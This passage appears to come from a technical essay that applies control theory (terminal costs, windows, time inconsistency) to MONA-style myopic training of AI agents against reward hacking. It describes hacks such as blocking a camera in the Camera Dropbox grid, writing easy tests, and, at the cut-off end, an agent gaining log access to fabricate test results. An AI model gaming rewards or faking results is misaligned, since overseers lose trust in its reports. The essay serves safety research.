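An engineer can sometimes remove the overshoot by changing the stage cost. Suppose the penalty on effort in the doubling system is λu² instead of u². A two-step controller then multiplies x by 2λ/(1 + λ) at every step. Under the original cost, where λ = 1, this factor is 1 and x stays the same size. Any smaller λ makes x shrink, and λ = 0.1 shrinks it to 18% of its value at each step. Developers can do something similar by rewarding intermediate progress, though an agent might learn to hack any reward they add.

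The formula requires a value for B, which an engineer can get without solving the infinite-horizon problem. Any workable policy has a total cost at least as high as the best one, so it provides a valid if pessimistic B. Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* for goods moving through a network with limited storage and transport. They design a simple routing policy that respects the limits, calculate its cost, and obtain B = 6.4. The formula then requires a window of 12 steps, and a window of 16 guarantees α = 0.54. In their simulation, the 16-step controller cost 56.5, about half the simple policy's 112. They describe the required window as conservative because it has to cover every starting state.

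It is hard to see how a developer could do the same for a language-model agent. The theory assumes exact planning with a correct model, non-negative costs, and a target where the agent can stay at zero cost. It also needs one B that holds in every state the agent might reach. An open-ended task such as maintaining a codebase has no obvious target, and nobody has such a bound for it. The comparison behind B can still suggest when a window is too short. If doing a piece of work properly costs 20 times as much as neglecting it for one step, a ten-step window without approval will probably be too short.

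A larger α is also less clearly desirable in training than in control. As N grows, α approaches 1 and the controller's total cost approaches the lowest possible. An engineer who trusts the stage cost wants this. In training, it means the agent gets nearly the most reward possible under the written reward function, and the behaviour that gets the most may be a hack.

### When a longer window does worse

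A longer window can hurt, though it never did in the examples so far. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in the appendix to the MONA paper. The agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path, and everything after that is fixed. With a one-step window it takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, but with a two-step window it takes the lower path and earns −91.

Rewards like these produce the reversal:

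| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total for N = 1 | Total for N = 2 | Total for N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

The one-step agent does well only because the path with the better first step happens to be better overall. The two-step agent looks further ahead, but its window ends just before the step that matters most. Only a window that covers the whole episode guarantees the best total. Below that length, a longer window can do better or worse than a shorter one, depending on which rewards it includes.

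This is consistent with the control results. Subtracting each reward from 100 gives non-negative costs without changing the ranking of the paths in any window. The costs are 99, 110 and 0 on the upper path and 101, 90 and 200 on the lower one. After the first step of the lower path, the remaining cost of 290 is 3.2 times the cost of the next step, so B is 3.2 and the formula requires a window of five steps, but the whole episode has only three. The results guarantee good performance once the window is long enough, but they don't guarantee that performance improves steadily as the window grows toward that length.

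Farquhar and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about safety. They treat the horizon as a way to trade safety against performance, and they say that a longer horizon usually, but not always, makes an agent more powerful. An agent can carry out a hack that takes more steps than its window covers if the preparatory steps happen to be rewarded on their own. In their programming environment, for example, a model might write easy tests because they are easier to get right, without considering the code it will write next.

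Their proof about MONA's incentives doesn't exclude this, since it shows only that the agent gains nothing in training from preparing a later hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones the agent has optimized for. They argue that long sequences of actions that look good but do harm are rare in the real world, so an agent is very unlikely to find one without planning it. That seems plausible for elaborate schemes, but it is less reassuring when the preparation is also the easiest way to earn the immediate reward, as it could be with the tests.

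## What the terminal estimate must satisfy

An inaccurate terminal estimate can still make up for a short window, even one of a single step. Control theorists have a condition on the terminal cost that guarantees stability and allows very large errors, provided the estimate errs towards caution in a consistent way.

### A terminal cost that falls fast enough

Rawlings and colleagues state the condition for every state $s$ in the terminal region. The controller must have at least one permitted action $a$ that keeps the next state $s'$ inside the region and satisfies

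$$V_f(s')\le V_f(s)-\ell(s,a)$$

The terminal cost, which estimates the remaining cost, must drop at each step by at least that step's stage cost. It must also be zero at the target, and the stage cost must be positive everywhere else.

In the software agent example, the agent loses one minute per step to a slow test suite and can repair it in three minutes. Let $V_f$ be 0 once the suite is repaired. While the suite is slow, only repairing it can satisfy the inequality, so $V_f(\text{slow})$ must be at least 3. The true remaining cost is exactly 3, but an estimate of 1,000 would also satisfy the inequality. With a one-step window, the agent compares $1+V_f(\text{slow})$ for waiting with 3 for repairing, so it repairs whenever $V_f(\text{slow})$ is above 2. Without a terminal cost, it needed a window of four steps.

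The proof of stability compares two successive plans. Suppose a controller with a three-step window has planned actions $a_0,a_1,a_2$, which lead through $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$ in the terminal region. The planned total is $\ell_0+\ell_1+\ell_2+V_f(s_3)$. The controller applies $a_0$ and arrives at $s_1$, as predicted. Before it optimizes again, it could put together a new plan from the old one:

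1. Drop $a_0$, which lowers the total by $\ell_0$.
2. Keep $a_1$ and $a_2$, which cost the same as before and still lead to $s_3$.
3. Append the action that the condition guarantees at $s_3$. This replaces $V_f(s_3)$ with $\ell_3+V_f(s_4)$, which is no larger.

The new plan costs at most the old total minus $\ell_0$, and the optimizer may find something cheaper still. The same steps work for any window, so

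$$V_N(s_1)\le V_N(s_0)-\ell(s_0,a_0)$$

where $V_N$ is the lowest planned total, now including the terminal cost. This is the inequality from relaxed dynamic programming with α = 1. The planned total falls at every step by at least that step's cost, and it cannot fall below zero. Stage costs must therefore shrink towards zero, and the process settles at the target.

Summing the inequality over the whole run makes the $V_N$ terms telescope, so the controller incurs a cost of at most $V_N(s_0)$, the total for its first plan. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, warns that this total may be considerably larger than the lowest possible cost, because the condition allows the terminal cost to be too high. Lengthening the window never raises the planned total under these conditions, and the total approaches the lowest possible cost as $N$ grows.

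The argument holds for any plan no worse than the shifted one, even if it is not the best plan. Rawlings and colleagues use this to design controllers for problems too hard to solve exactly. Such a controller stores the shifted plan, uses the available computing time to try to improve it, and falls back on it if the search finds nothing better. Near the target, the stored plan's cost must also be at most $V_f$. A trained policy is never exactly optimal either, but it normally has no stored plan to fall back on, so this part of the guarantee does not apply to it.

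### Never running out of plans

The shifted plan also matters when a process has hard limits. If the old plan respected the limits and ended in the terminal region, the shifted plan does too, so the optimizer always has at least one permitted plan. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. A controller without it can steer the process into a state from which every plan breaks a limit.

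In the doubling system x⁺ = 2x + u, suppose the correction u must lie between −1 and 1, and x must stay between −2 and 2. Once x is above 1, even the largest correction cannot stop its growth. From 1.1 it goes to 1.2 at best, then 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. A controller that checks only the next state detects no problem until x reaches 1.8, although leaving the allowed range was already unavoidable at 1.1.

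A terminal region keeps the controller away from such states. With a terminal cost of 4.236x², the action that satisfies the condition is u = −1.618x, which stays within the limit on u when x is between −0.618 and 0.618. That interval can serve as the terminal region. A one-step plan can reach it from any x up to 0.809, a two-step plan from any x up to 0.905, and a three-step plan from any x up to 0.952. As plans get longer, this upper limit approaches 1 but never reaches it.

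Mayne (2015) points out in *Robust and Stochastic MPC* that the terminal region constrains the optimization problem, not the system. A process at 0.95 is outside the region, but it has a permitted three-step plan that ends inside. Grüne describes the most direct alternative, which is to assume that the process can stay within its limits forever from every permitted state. Here that assumption is false for every x between 1 and 2, and it is generally very difficult to check for a realistic system.

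A language-model agent can always output something, so it never runs out of permitted actions in this sense. But it can still reach a state that the overseer cannot reliably judge, such as a codebase rewritten so heavily that no one can review it. The counterpart of a terminal region would be a rule that every window must end in a state the overseer can assess, for example with the code compiling and the changes small enough to read. With a one-step window, every state the agent reaches would have to meet this requirement.

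### The condition in terms of reward

Reversing the signs and adding a discount factor turns the condition into

$$W(s)\le\max_a\,\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma W(s')\,\big]$$

with an average over $s'$ if the next state is random. The overseer must never rate a state above what one more well-chosen step can deliver, counting that step's reward and the discounted rating of the state it leads to. The corresponding guarantee is that the agent earns at least the total it planned for.

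The workshop from the first section shows what this allows. Its machine is either good, with a true value of 12, or worn, with a true value of 4, and γ is one half. The table gives the results of several pairs of ratings for an agent that starts with a worn machine and has a one-step window.

| Rating when good | Rating when worn | Meets the condition | What the agent does | Planned total | Total earned |
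|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | Yes | Services when worn, runs when good | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | Yes | Services when worn, runs when good | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Always runs | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 20 | No | Always runs | 11 | 2 |
| 48 | 16 | No | Always services | 22 | −4 |

With ratings of 10 and 3, the overseer undervalues both states and the agent still behaves perfectly. Ratings of zero also meet the condition, because the owner can earn something in either state. But the condition guarantees only that the agent will earn at least its planned total, so the guarantee is weak when that total is low. With ratings of zero, the agent plans for a total of 1, earns 2, and runs a worn machine forever.

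In control, a terminal cost of zero is instead the most optimistic estimate possible, because costs are never negative. Grüne shows that it can meet the condition only if the terminal region is just the target itself. The condition also gives a stronger guarantee in control, since a process with a finite total cost over unlimited time must eventually stop incurring costs. For an agent with a discounted reward or a fixed deadline, the condition guarantees a minimum return but not that the agent will settle anywhere.

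Ratings can be below the true values and still break the condition. Suppose the overseer gives a good machine a rating of 11 and the state that follows a rating of 1, both below the true values. Running the good machine yields only 10 plus half of 1, or 10.5, which is less than 11. The next state's rating is too low to support the good machine's. A high rating needs at least one path on which each state's rating is no more than the immediate reward plus the discounted rating of the next state.

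Conversely, some ratings that break the condition do no harm. Adding 5 to both true values gives 17 and 9, which are too high to meet the condition. The agent still acts exactly as it would with accurate ratings, because it only compares its options and the extra 5 raises them all equally.

### What errors cost in the doubling system

The effect of a wrong terminal estimate is easy to calculate for the doubling system without limits. Give it a terminal cost of px² and a one-step window. The earlier calculation for longer windows applies with p in place of $P_N$, so the next state is 2x/(1 + p), and x shrinks only if p is above 1. The classical condition is stricter. Some correction must bring the step's cost plus the new terminal cost down to px² or less, which means

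$$1+\frac{4p}{1+p}\le p$$

This holds when p is at least 4.236, which is also the true cost of the best policy. The table gives costs when starting at x = 1.

| p | State multiplied by | Planned cost | Actual cost of running forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 3.18 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 5.0 |
| 4.236 | 0.38 | 4.236 | 4.236 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Without limit | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |

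When p meets the condition, the actual cost never exceeds the planned cost. When p is below 4.236, the actual cost is higher than planned, and at p = 1.2 it is four times the planned cost. Values between 1 and 4.236 still stabilize the system, so the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. At p = 3, for instance, the controller is identical to the one with a three-step window and no terminal cost, because 3 is the lowest cost of the remaining two steps.

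Underestimating the future cost is ruinous in this example, while overestimating it, however badly, adds at most 18% to the cost. A controller with a huge p brings x to zero in one step, at a cost of x² + (2x)² = 5x². This is close to the optimal cost because a system that doubles at every step needs large corrections anyway.

Overestimating the terminal cost does more harm when acting quickly is heavily penalized. Suppose the backlog does not grow by itself, so x⁺ = x + u, and the stage cost is x² + 100u². The best policy works the backlog off gradually for a total cost of 10.5x². A controller with an unlimited p clears it at once and incurs 101x², almost ten times as much. Moderate errors in either direction do similar harm, since halving the correct p adds 22% to the total and doubling it adds 20%.

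Pessimism also does harm when it makes the better option look worse. Suppose the software agent can repair its slow test suite in 3 minutes or replace it in 30, and either would remove the delay for good. The overseer correctly expects no further trouble from a new suite but wrongly expects 40 minutes of it from a repaired one, and puts the remaining cost of the slow suite at 30 minutes. These estimates satisfy the inequality in every state. The agent replaces the suite and loses 30 minutes, as planned, when the 3-minute repair would have been enough. MONA's designers accept losses of this kind.

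### Approval based on an expert's value

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about MONA that are closely related to the classical condition. Their Theorem C.3 shows that a one-step agent behaves optimally if it is trained on the immediate reward plus ideal approval, which equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy. The proof is one line because the agent's objective is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

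If $W$ is the optimal value function $V$, applying the Bellman equation $N$ times shows that, for any $N$, the best $N$-step total from $s_0$ is $V(s_0)$ and the first action of the best plan is optimal. So with a perfect overseer, the length of the window doesn't affect the result.

Theorem C.4 is more useful because it doesn't require a perfect overseer. Here, approval equals the value of the next state under some expert's policy, which may be far from optimal. The theorem guarantees that the one-step agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. An expert's value function always meets the condition, since the expert's action achieves exactly the value the function assigns and the best action achieves at least that much. The backup controller in Chen and Allgöwer's scheme provides a terminal cost in the same way.

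Suppose the workshop's expert never services anything. Under that policy, a good machine is worth 11 and a worn one 2. An agent that relies on these values compares 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 for running a worn machine with −2 + ½ × 11 = 3.5 for servicing it. It therefore services worn machines and runs good ones, which is the best policy, even though the values come from an expert who doesn't follow it.

The argument about shifted plans extends Theorem C.4 to N steps. Write $J_N^*(s)$ for the best N-step total when $W$ is the expert's value function $V^{\text{expert}}$. Appending the expert's action to a plan leaves the total unchanged, and a better action can only raise it. Therefore

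$$V^{\text{expert}}(s)\le J_1^*(s)\le J_2^*(s)\le\dots\le J_N^*(s)\le V^{\text{agent}}(s)$$

where the agent takes the first action of the best N-step plan in every state. A longer window raises the guaranteed minimum, although the return itself may not rise at every step. An agent that learns from samples may not follow the best plan for the rest of its window, so the chain does not automatically apply to it.

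Even a policy that performs poorly can provide a good estimate. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) speeds up learning by shortening the agent's horizon and adding a rough estimate of the value beyond it. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a chain of ten states, and the best policy always goes right. The paper compares an estimate based on a short-sighted policy with one based on random moves. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain much as the optimal ones did. With the discount factor halved, the agent found the best policy using the random policy's values but not the short-sighted policy's.

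Both estimates in that example were value functions of real policies, so both met the condition. The condition ensures that the agent does at least as well as the policy behind the estimate. How much better it does depends on whether the estimate ranks states correctly. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a deliberately pessimistic method can extract suitable estimates from recorded data. They reduce the estimate's influence as training continues, whereas MONA uses the overseer's judgement throughout.

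These guarantees all concern the *specified* reward, meaning the reward as the developer wrote it. In Camera Dropbox, the highest specified reward comes from blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Ideal approval in the sense of Theorem C.3 would therefore favour the moves that block the camera, and a one-step agent would learn the hack. Better forecasting does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if an overseer used a prediction market, traders could notice a hack, correctly forecast a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the hack.

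For their main grid-world experiments, Farquhar and colleagues instead took approval from a policy that pushes in one box as intended, which is the case covered by Theorem C.4. The theorem then guarantees that the agent earns at least that policy's specified reward. It does not rule out earning more, and in this grid the agent can earn much more by blocking the camera. The rising minimum in the chain above is therefore desirable only if the specified reward is correct.

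The condition sets no lower limit on ratings, so a cautious overseer can rate every state with a blocked camera at −100 without losing the guarantee, provided the ratings along the intended route still satisfy the condition. The overseer can mark down a route it distrusts without inflating the ratings of another.

### Doing without terminal conditions

Engineers have looked for ways to avoid designing a terminal cost and a terminal region. David Mayne, who co-wrote the 2000 survey and the textbook by Rawlings and colleagues, published a defence of terminal conditions in 2013. One of his results, which the textbook restates, is that the optimization needs a terminal region in which the process can remain if every state with a permitted plan of some length is to have a longer one too. This property ensures recursive feasibility. The limits of 0.618, 0.809, 0.905 and 0.952 in the earlier example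 have this nested pattern.

In *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint*, Limon, Alamo and colleagues (2006) removed the terminal region constraint from the optimization and multiplied the terminal cost by a weight λ of at least 1. Multiplying is safe because a terminal cost that fell by at least $\ell$ now falls by at least $\lambda\ell$. They then showed that the controller's plans often still end in the region.

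They suppose that a best plan ends outside the region. It cannot have entered the region earlier, because staying there would have given a lower total cost. Let $d$ be a lower bound on the stage cost outside the region, and let β be the unweighted terminal cost at its edge. Each of the plan's $N$ steps then has a stage cost of at least $d$, and the weighted terminal cost is above λβ, so the total is above $Nd+\lambda\beta$. If the lowest total cost from some state is at most $Nd+\lambda\beta$, the best plan from that state must therefore end inside the region.

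A larger λ makes the argument hold for more starting states, but Limon and colleagues point out that it also makes the terminal cost a worse approximation of the true remaining cost, which harms performance. They suggest reducing λ step by step as the process approaches its target.

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez et al., 2026) also removes the need to design a terminal cost. Its controller plans N steps at normal cost, then M more with costs multiplied by λ. Because the controller also optimizes these extra steps, they act as a terminal cost of $\lambda V_M(s_N)$, where $V_M$ is the lowest cost of M steps with no terminal cost. If M is large enough, each step near the target lowers $V_M$ by at least a fraction α of the stage cost. If λ is also at least 1/α, $\lambda V_M$ falls by at least the full stage cost, as the classical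 condition requires.

In the doubling system, a three-step tail has a lowest cost of 4x² and an α of 0.92. The smallest weight that Perez and colleagues' rule permits is therefore 1.083, which gives a terminal cost of 4.33x², just above the required 4.236x². Their own example has two state variables, a tail of six steps and an α of 0.76, so the weight must be at least 1.31. They raise it as far as 10,000 to enlarge the set of starting states with a guarantee. Their bound on the controller's total cost is λ times the ideal, which is informative at 1.31 and practically meaningless at 10,000. (The actual cost can be much lower, as it was in the doubling system when p grew without limit.)

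Perez and colleagues avoid much of the design work, but their proof still relies on a terminal cost that meets the condition and a region that the plan must reach. Mayne's case for terminal conditions therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the controller can satisfy them implicitly, without an engineer specifying the cost or the region by hand.

Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, depart further from the classical approach. One of their examples is the doubling system with a stage cost of u², which penalizes effort but not the backlog. Without a terminal cost, the controller does nothing and x keeps doubling. A terminal cost of ax² stabilizes the system for any positive a if the window is long enough. With a = 0.1, three steps are enough, whereas the classical condition would require a to be at least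 3.

Grüne and Zanon also explain that if the terminal cost is too low in some distant state, moving there by the end of the window can cost less in total than staying at the target, so the controller may leave the target. Similarly, an agent could abandon finished work if its overseer overrated some other state.

A terminal cost can be useful even if the running controller never includes it. *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability* (Schulze Darup and Cannon) uses terminal costs and regions to calculate how long the window must be for a controller that has neither.

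In training, a developer might multiply approval by a weight λ to give the overseer more influence. If all rewards are zero or negative, this is as safe as it is in control. But if rewards are positive, a larger weight makes the ratings more optimistic. The ratings of 48 and 16 in the workshop table are the accurate ones multiplied by four, and with them the agent services a good machine every day and never runs it. When all rewards are positive, a weight below 1 preserves the condition.

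### Could a human overseer meet the condition?

Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, and the most cautious one fits the condition best. In it, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and rates an action by how much it would help. If the predictions are right, the ratings are an expert's value function and Theorem C.4 applies. The overseer only needs to know how well their own way of finishing would turn out, not which way is best.

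Farquhar and colleagues consider this method too restrictive for many tasks, because people can often evaluate a plan they could not carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the work. Such ratings meet the condition only if the agent has a next step that delivers what the overseer expects. The overseer therefore has to judge the agent's ability as well as the task, and overestimating that ability violates the condition.

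An overseer who gives a best guess will sometimes guess too high, so a developer could instead ask what result the overseer would be willing to guarantee from this state. Lower answers may make the agent pass up good options, but they are more likely to meet the condition. The answers must also be in the same units as the reward. A score out of ten for "promising work" has no fixed relation to the reward for passing a test, and the workshop shows what a wrong scale can do.

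Testing the condition takes much less time than checking whether a forecast came true at the end of a long project. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Pick a state that the overseer has rated.
2. Let a capable person or a trusted agent take one step from it, and record the reward.
3. Have someone who has not seen the original rating rate the new state.
4. Compare the original rating with the reward plus the discounted new rating.

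If the original rating is no higher, the condition holds in that state, provided the new rating follows the same standard. If the outcome is random, the developer has to repeat the step and average the results. If the original rating is higher, the overseer may have been too optimistic, or whoever took the step may have missed a better action.

Small violations can add up over an episode. Suppose the ratings exceed what one more step can deliver by at most δ. Without discounting, the shifted-plan argument then shows that an agent with an N-step window earns at least its planned total minus δ(T − N) in an episode of T steps, because it appends a new step to its plan T − N times. In a 50-step episode with a one-step window, an excess of 0.01 per step could leave the agent 0.49 short of its planned total, which is about half the reward for a box in Camera Dropbox.

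Without discounting, the one-step test can also miss a forecast that never comes true. An overseer might rate an unfinished project at 10, then rate it at 10 again after a step that earns nothing. The comparison passes because 10 is no more than 0 + 10, and this can continue until the deadline. In control, the positive stage cost prevents this by requiring the terminal cost to fall at every step until the state reaches the target. In training, a developer would need a discount factor, a cost per step, or a final check in which the rating drops to zero and only rewards count.

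Testing a sample of states cannot show that the condition holds everywhere, and training may lead the agent to states that nobody sampled. The test uses the specified reward, so a hack that raises the reward for the step makes the test easier to pass. The developer also has to keep the test results out of the approval, or later rewards will influence training again.

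## Who chooses the later steps in the window

When a window covers several steps, the credit for an action depends partly on what the agent does next. The guarantees so far mostly assumed a controller that chooses those later actions as part of its best plan. Training can work differently, and what the agent learns then depends on which of these schemes the developer uses:

- *Replanning*, as in MPC. The agent plans N actions, carries out the first, and plans N actions again.
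- *Fixed blocks*. The agent plans N actions, carries out all of them, and then plans the next N.
- *A single policy*. Training credits every action with the next N rewards, and the later actions that help earn those rewards come from the same policy.

With N = 1 the schemes are identical, because the window contains no later action.

### A stock to maintain or harvest

Suppose an agent manages a stock, such as a forest. At each step it can maintain the stock, which earns 0.3 and leaves it intact, or harvest it, which earns 1 and ends the episode. There is no deadline, no discounting and, for now, no terminal estimate. Maintaining is better in the long run, since four steps of it earn 1.2, more than a harvest does.

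A plan that harvests on step k of the window earns 0.3(k − 1) + 1, which increases with k. A plan that never harvests earns 0.3N, which is 0.7 less than a plan that harvests on the last step earns. The best plan is therefore to maintain for N − 1 steps and then harvest.

An agent that replans carries out only the first step of this plan. With N = 1, that step is the harvest. With N = 2 or more, it is maintenance, and the agent then faces the same choice with a new window, so it never harvests even though every plan includes a harvest.

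An agent that works in fixed blocks carries out the whole plan, so it harvests on step N, for a total of 0.3(N − 1) + 1. A longer block only delays the harvest.

The credit a single policy gets for maintaining depends on what it will do afterwards. If it will always maintain, maintaining now brings 0.3N within the window, compared with 1 for harvesting, so harvesting is better up to N = 3, where maintaining brings 0.9. From N = 4, always maintaining brings at least 1.2, and a later harvest inside the window would bring the total to at least 1.3, so maintaining now is better whatever the policy does later.

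With N = 2, neither constant policy survives training. If the policy always maintains, harvesting gets more credit (1 against 0.6). If it always harvests, maintaining first gets more credit, because 0.3 now and 1 at the next step make 1.3. Suppose instead that the policy harvests with probability p at each step. The next step then earns 0.3 + 0.7p on average, and the two actions get equal credit when

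$$0.3+(0.3+0.7p)=1$$

which gives p = 4/7. This is the only *stationary equilibrium*, meaning the only fixed probability that training has no reason to change. Above 4/7 maintaining gets more credit and training lowers p, while below 4/7 it raises p. The agent earns only 1.225 on average before the episode ends.

The same calculation for N = 3 gives 0.7p² − 1.1p + 0.1 = 0, so p is about 0.097. The agent then maintains the stock for about nine steps on average and earns about 3.8.

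| Window N | Replanning | Fixed blocks | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harvests at once | Harvests at once | Harvests at once |
| 2 | Maintains forever | Harvests on step 2 | Harvests with probability 57% at each step |
| 3 | Maintains forever | Harvests on step 3 | Harvests with probability 9.7% at each step |
| 4 or more | Maintains forever | Harvests on step N | Maintains forever |

The single policy in the table does not take the step number as an input. If it did, other equilibria would exist. With N = 2, for example, the policy could harvest on even steps and maintain on odd ones, or the reverse, and either way the stock would be gone by the second step.

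Training code that cuts episodes into separate pieces, as Heath's does, mixes the schemes. If the policy can detect its position in the piece, it will learn to harvest on the last step, as with fixed blocks. Otherwise, each action gets credit for (N + 1)/2 rewards on average, so always maintaining is worthwhile only if 0.3(N + 1)/2 is above 1, which requires N to be at least 6 instead of 4.

A terminal estimate removes these differences. If the overseer rates the intact stock at W and a harvested one at 0, maintaining throughout the window brings 0.3N + W, which beats harvesting on the last step whenever W is above 0.7. Both planning schemes and the single policy then maintain forever, for any N. The single policy maintains because harvesting immediately brings only 1. If it maintains now, it gets at least 1.3 when a later harvest falls inside the window, and 0.3N + W, which is also above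 1, when the stock survives the window.

The overseer doesn't need to be very accurate. As long as one more step remains, the stock's true value is at least 1, because the agent could harvest it. With a longer window, the single policy also depends less on the rating W. Always maintaining is worthwhile when W is above 0.7 for N = 1, 0.4 for N = 2 and 0.1 for N = 3. With fixed blocks, the rating must be above 0.7 at every length.

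### Why plans depart at the end

Ordinary MPC penalizes the distance from a target that an engineer has chosen. *Economic MPC* directly optimizes a quantity such as profit or energy use, and the controller computes where the process should run. Its plans often end like the plan for the stock.

Such plans typically move to the best steady state, stay close to it for most of the window, and leave near the end. This is called the *turnpike property*, after American toll highways, because taking the highway is faster on a long enough journey even if it adds some distance at either end. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) credits the name to the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow in 1958, but notes that Ramsey had observed the pattern in 1928 and von Neumann in 1938. Formally, for any margin around the steady state, the number of steps an optimal plan spends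 outside that margin has an upper limit that does not depend on the plan's length. Lengthening the plan therefore adds time near the steady state.

In one of Faulwasser and Grüne's examples, a fishery can sustain a fish density of up to 5, and the best steady density is 2.75. If there are few fish at the start, the optimal plan is to catch none until the density reaches 2.75, and then catch just enough to hold it there. Near the end, the plan is to fish at the maximum rate, because it assigns no value to fish left in the water.

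*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) describes a similar investment problem. An investor who puts x into a company gets back 5x^0.34 one period later and divides that between consumption and new investment. The best steady investment is about 2.23, which allows consumption of 4.34 per period. But towards the end of every plan, the investor reinvests less and less, and consumes almost the whole return in the last period.

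Grüne explains why these departures come at the end by using a *storage function* λ, which measures how much extra reward a plan can extract by running down the current state. Let $r^e$ be the reward per step at the best steady state. In reward terms, the condition is

$$r(s,a)-r^e\le\lambda(s)-\lambda(s')-\alpha(s)$$

where α is zero at the steady state and positive elsewhere. An action can earn more than the steady state only by using up storage, and every step spent away from the steady state has an additional cost of α.

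In the forest example, λ is 0.7 for the intact stock and 0 afterwards. Harvesting earns 0.7 more than maintaining and uses up all the storage. Each later step earns 0.3 less than maintaining would have.

Summing the inequality over a plan makes the λ terms telescope, so the total gain over the steady state is at most λ(s₀) − λ(s_N) minus the sum of the α terms. A plan that leaves the steady state and returns ends with the same storage it started with, so the α terms make its total lower than if it had stayed. A plan that leaves at the end does not have to restore the storage it uses. The terminal estimate therefore has to assign the intact stock a value at least 0.7 higher than the harvested one, to cancel the possible gain from using up the storage.

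Replanning prevents the controller from carrying out the departure, though the departure can still shift the first action slightly. Grüne shows this with the version of the doubling system that penalizes only effort, now with x confined between −2 and 2. Staying at x = 0 requires no effort. Without terminal conditions, every plan ends by reducing the effort and letting x drift to the limit. The running controller keeps x near 0 but not exactly at it. Solving the problem for positive starting values shows that x settles at about 0.19 for N = 5 and 0.006 for N = 10. If every plan must end at 0, x converges to 0.

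This reasoning assumes that staying in one state is the best long-run behaviour, but sometimes a cycle is better. Suppose a farmer can rent out a field for 1 per step, or earn nothing while sowing it and 3 from reaping at the next step. Renting it out immediately after reaping earns only 0.9. Alternating between sowing and reaping earns 1.5 per step, more than renting does. But a three-step plan has one step left over after a sow-and-reap cycle. If the field was not just reaped, renting first earns 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, whereas renting last earns 0 + 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. A farmer who replans at every step therefore rents first, faces the same choice at the next step, and rents forever.

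The same thing happens for every window with an odd number of steps, while every even window leads the farmer to sow. Carrying out two steps before replanning solves the problem for odd windows of three or more steps, because the farmer then gets as far as sowing. So carrying out more of each plan can help, even though it ruins the stock.

### Plans that change as the window moves

An agent that repeatedly plans to harvest at the end and then postpones the harvest is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that its plans change even though nothing unexpected has happened. At each time, an agent gives every future reward some weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that the agent is time-consistent in all environments if and only if the weights it uses at different times are proportional to each other.

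A moving window fails this test. With N = 2, an agent at step 1 gives the rewards at steps 2 and 3 weights of 1 and 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1. It now cares about a reward that it previously ignored, so it may want a different plan. A window that ends on a fixed date passes the test, so an agent partway through a fixed block has no reason to revise its plan.

If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the only consistent choice is to discount by the same factor at every step. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz, who published it in 1955. In the forest example, an agent with discount factor γ and no window compares harvesting now, for 1, with maintaining for one step and then harvesting, for 0.3 + γ. It maintains when γ is above 0.7, and replanning does not change this choice.

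Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent with a moving window can do very badly. Their agent may collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. With a two-step window it always prefers to wait one more step, so it collects nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no window waits twice and takes 3/4. An agent that keeps replanning can put off an action indefinitely, whether or not the action is worth taking. Postponement saves the forest, but it is harmful here, as it was for the agent that never repaired its test suite.

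The problem may be uncommon in practice. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare among them, presumably because few games have such rewards. They also prove that small inconsistencies cause only small losses, which suggests combining a discount factor with a long window. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, their bound implies that cutting off rewards after 50 steps loses at most about 0.1 out of a possible total of 10. The agent still gets no credit for anything beyond the cut-off.

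Economists distinguish several ways of dealing with time inconsistency, and these correspond closely to the training schemes. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who can endure quitting now or face a painful death later. A naive smoker keeps putting it off and never quits, which corresponds to replanning. Strotz described two alternatives. The smoker could commit to a plan, which corresponds to a fixed block, or look for a strategy that no future self would want to abandon. Strotz called the second approach consistent planning, and it corresponds to the equilibrium of a single policy. A trained policy can reach this equilibrium without predicting its future choices, because the rewards it gets credit for already depend on them.

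Consistent planning does not always give a unique answer. In Lattimore and Hutter's example with a two-step window, exactly two strategies are consistent. One collects a reward of 1/2 immediately, and the other collects 2/3 at the second step. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

### How later rewards get back in

When a single policy chooses every action, rewards beyond a window of two or more steps still have some influence on training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that these rewards affect how the policy acts later in the window, which in turn affects the credit for the current action. They expect the results to be hard to predict but probably more benign than if the distant rewards were optimized directly.

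A three-step episode shows how this can produce a hack longer than the window. Honest work earns a software agent 2 per step, and the window is N = 2. The agent also has the following options:

1. At step 1, it can spend time getting write access to the test log, which earns only 1.
2. At step 2, if it has access, it can fabricate test results instead of working, which earns 4.
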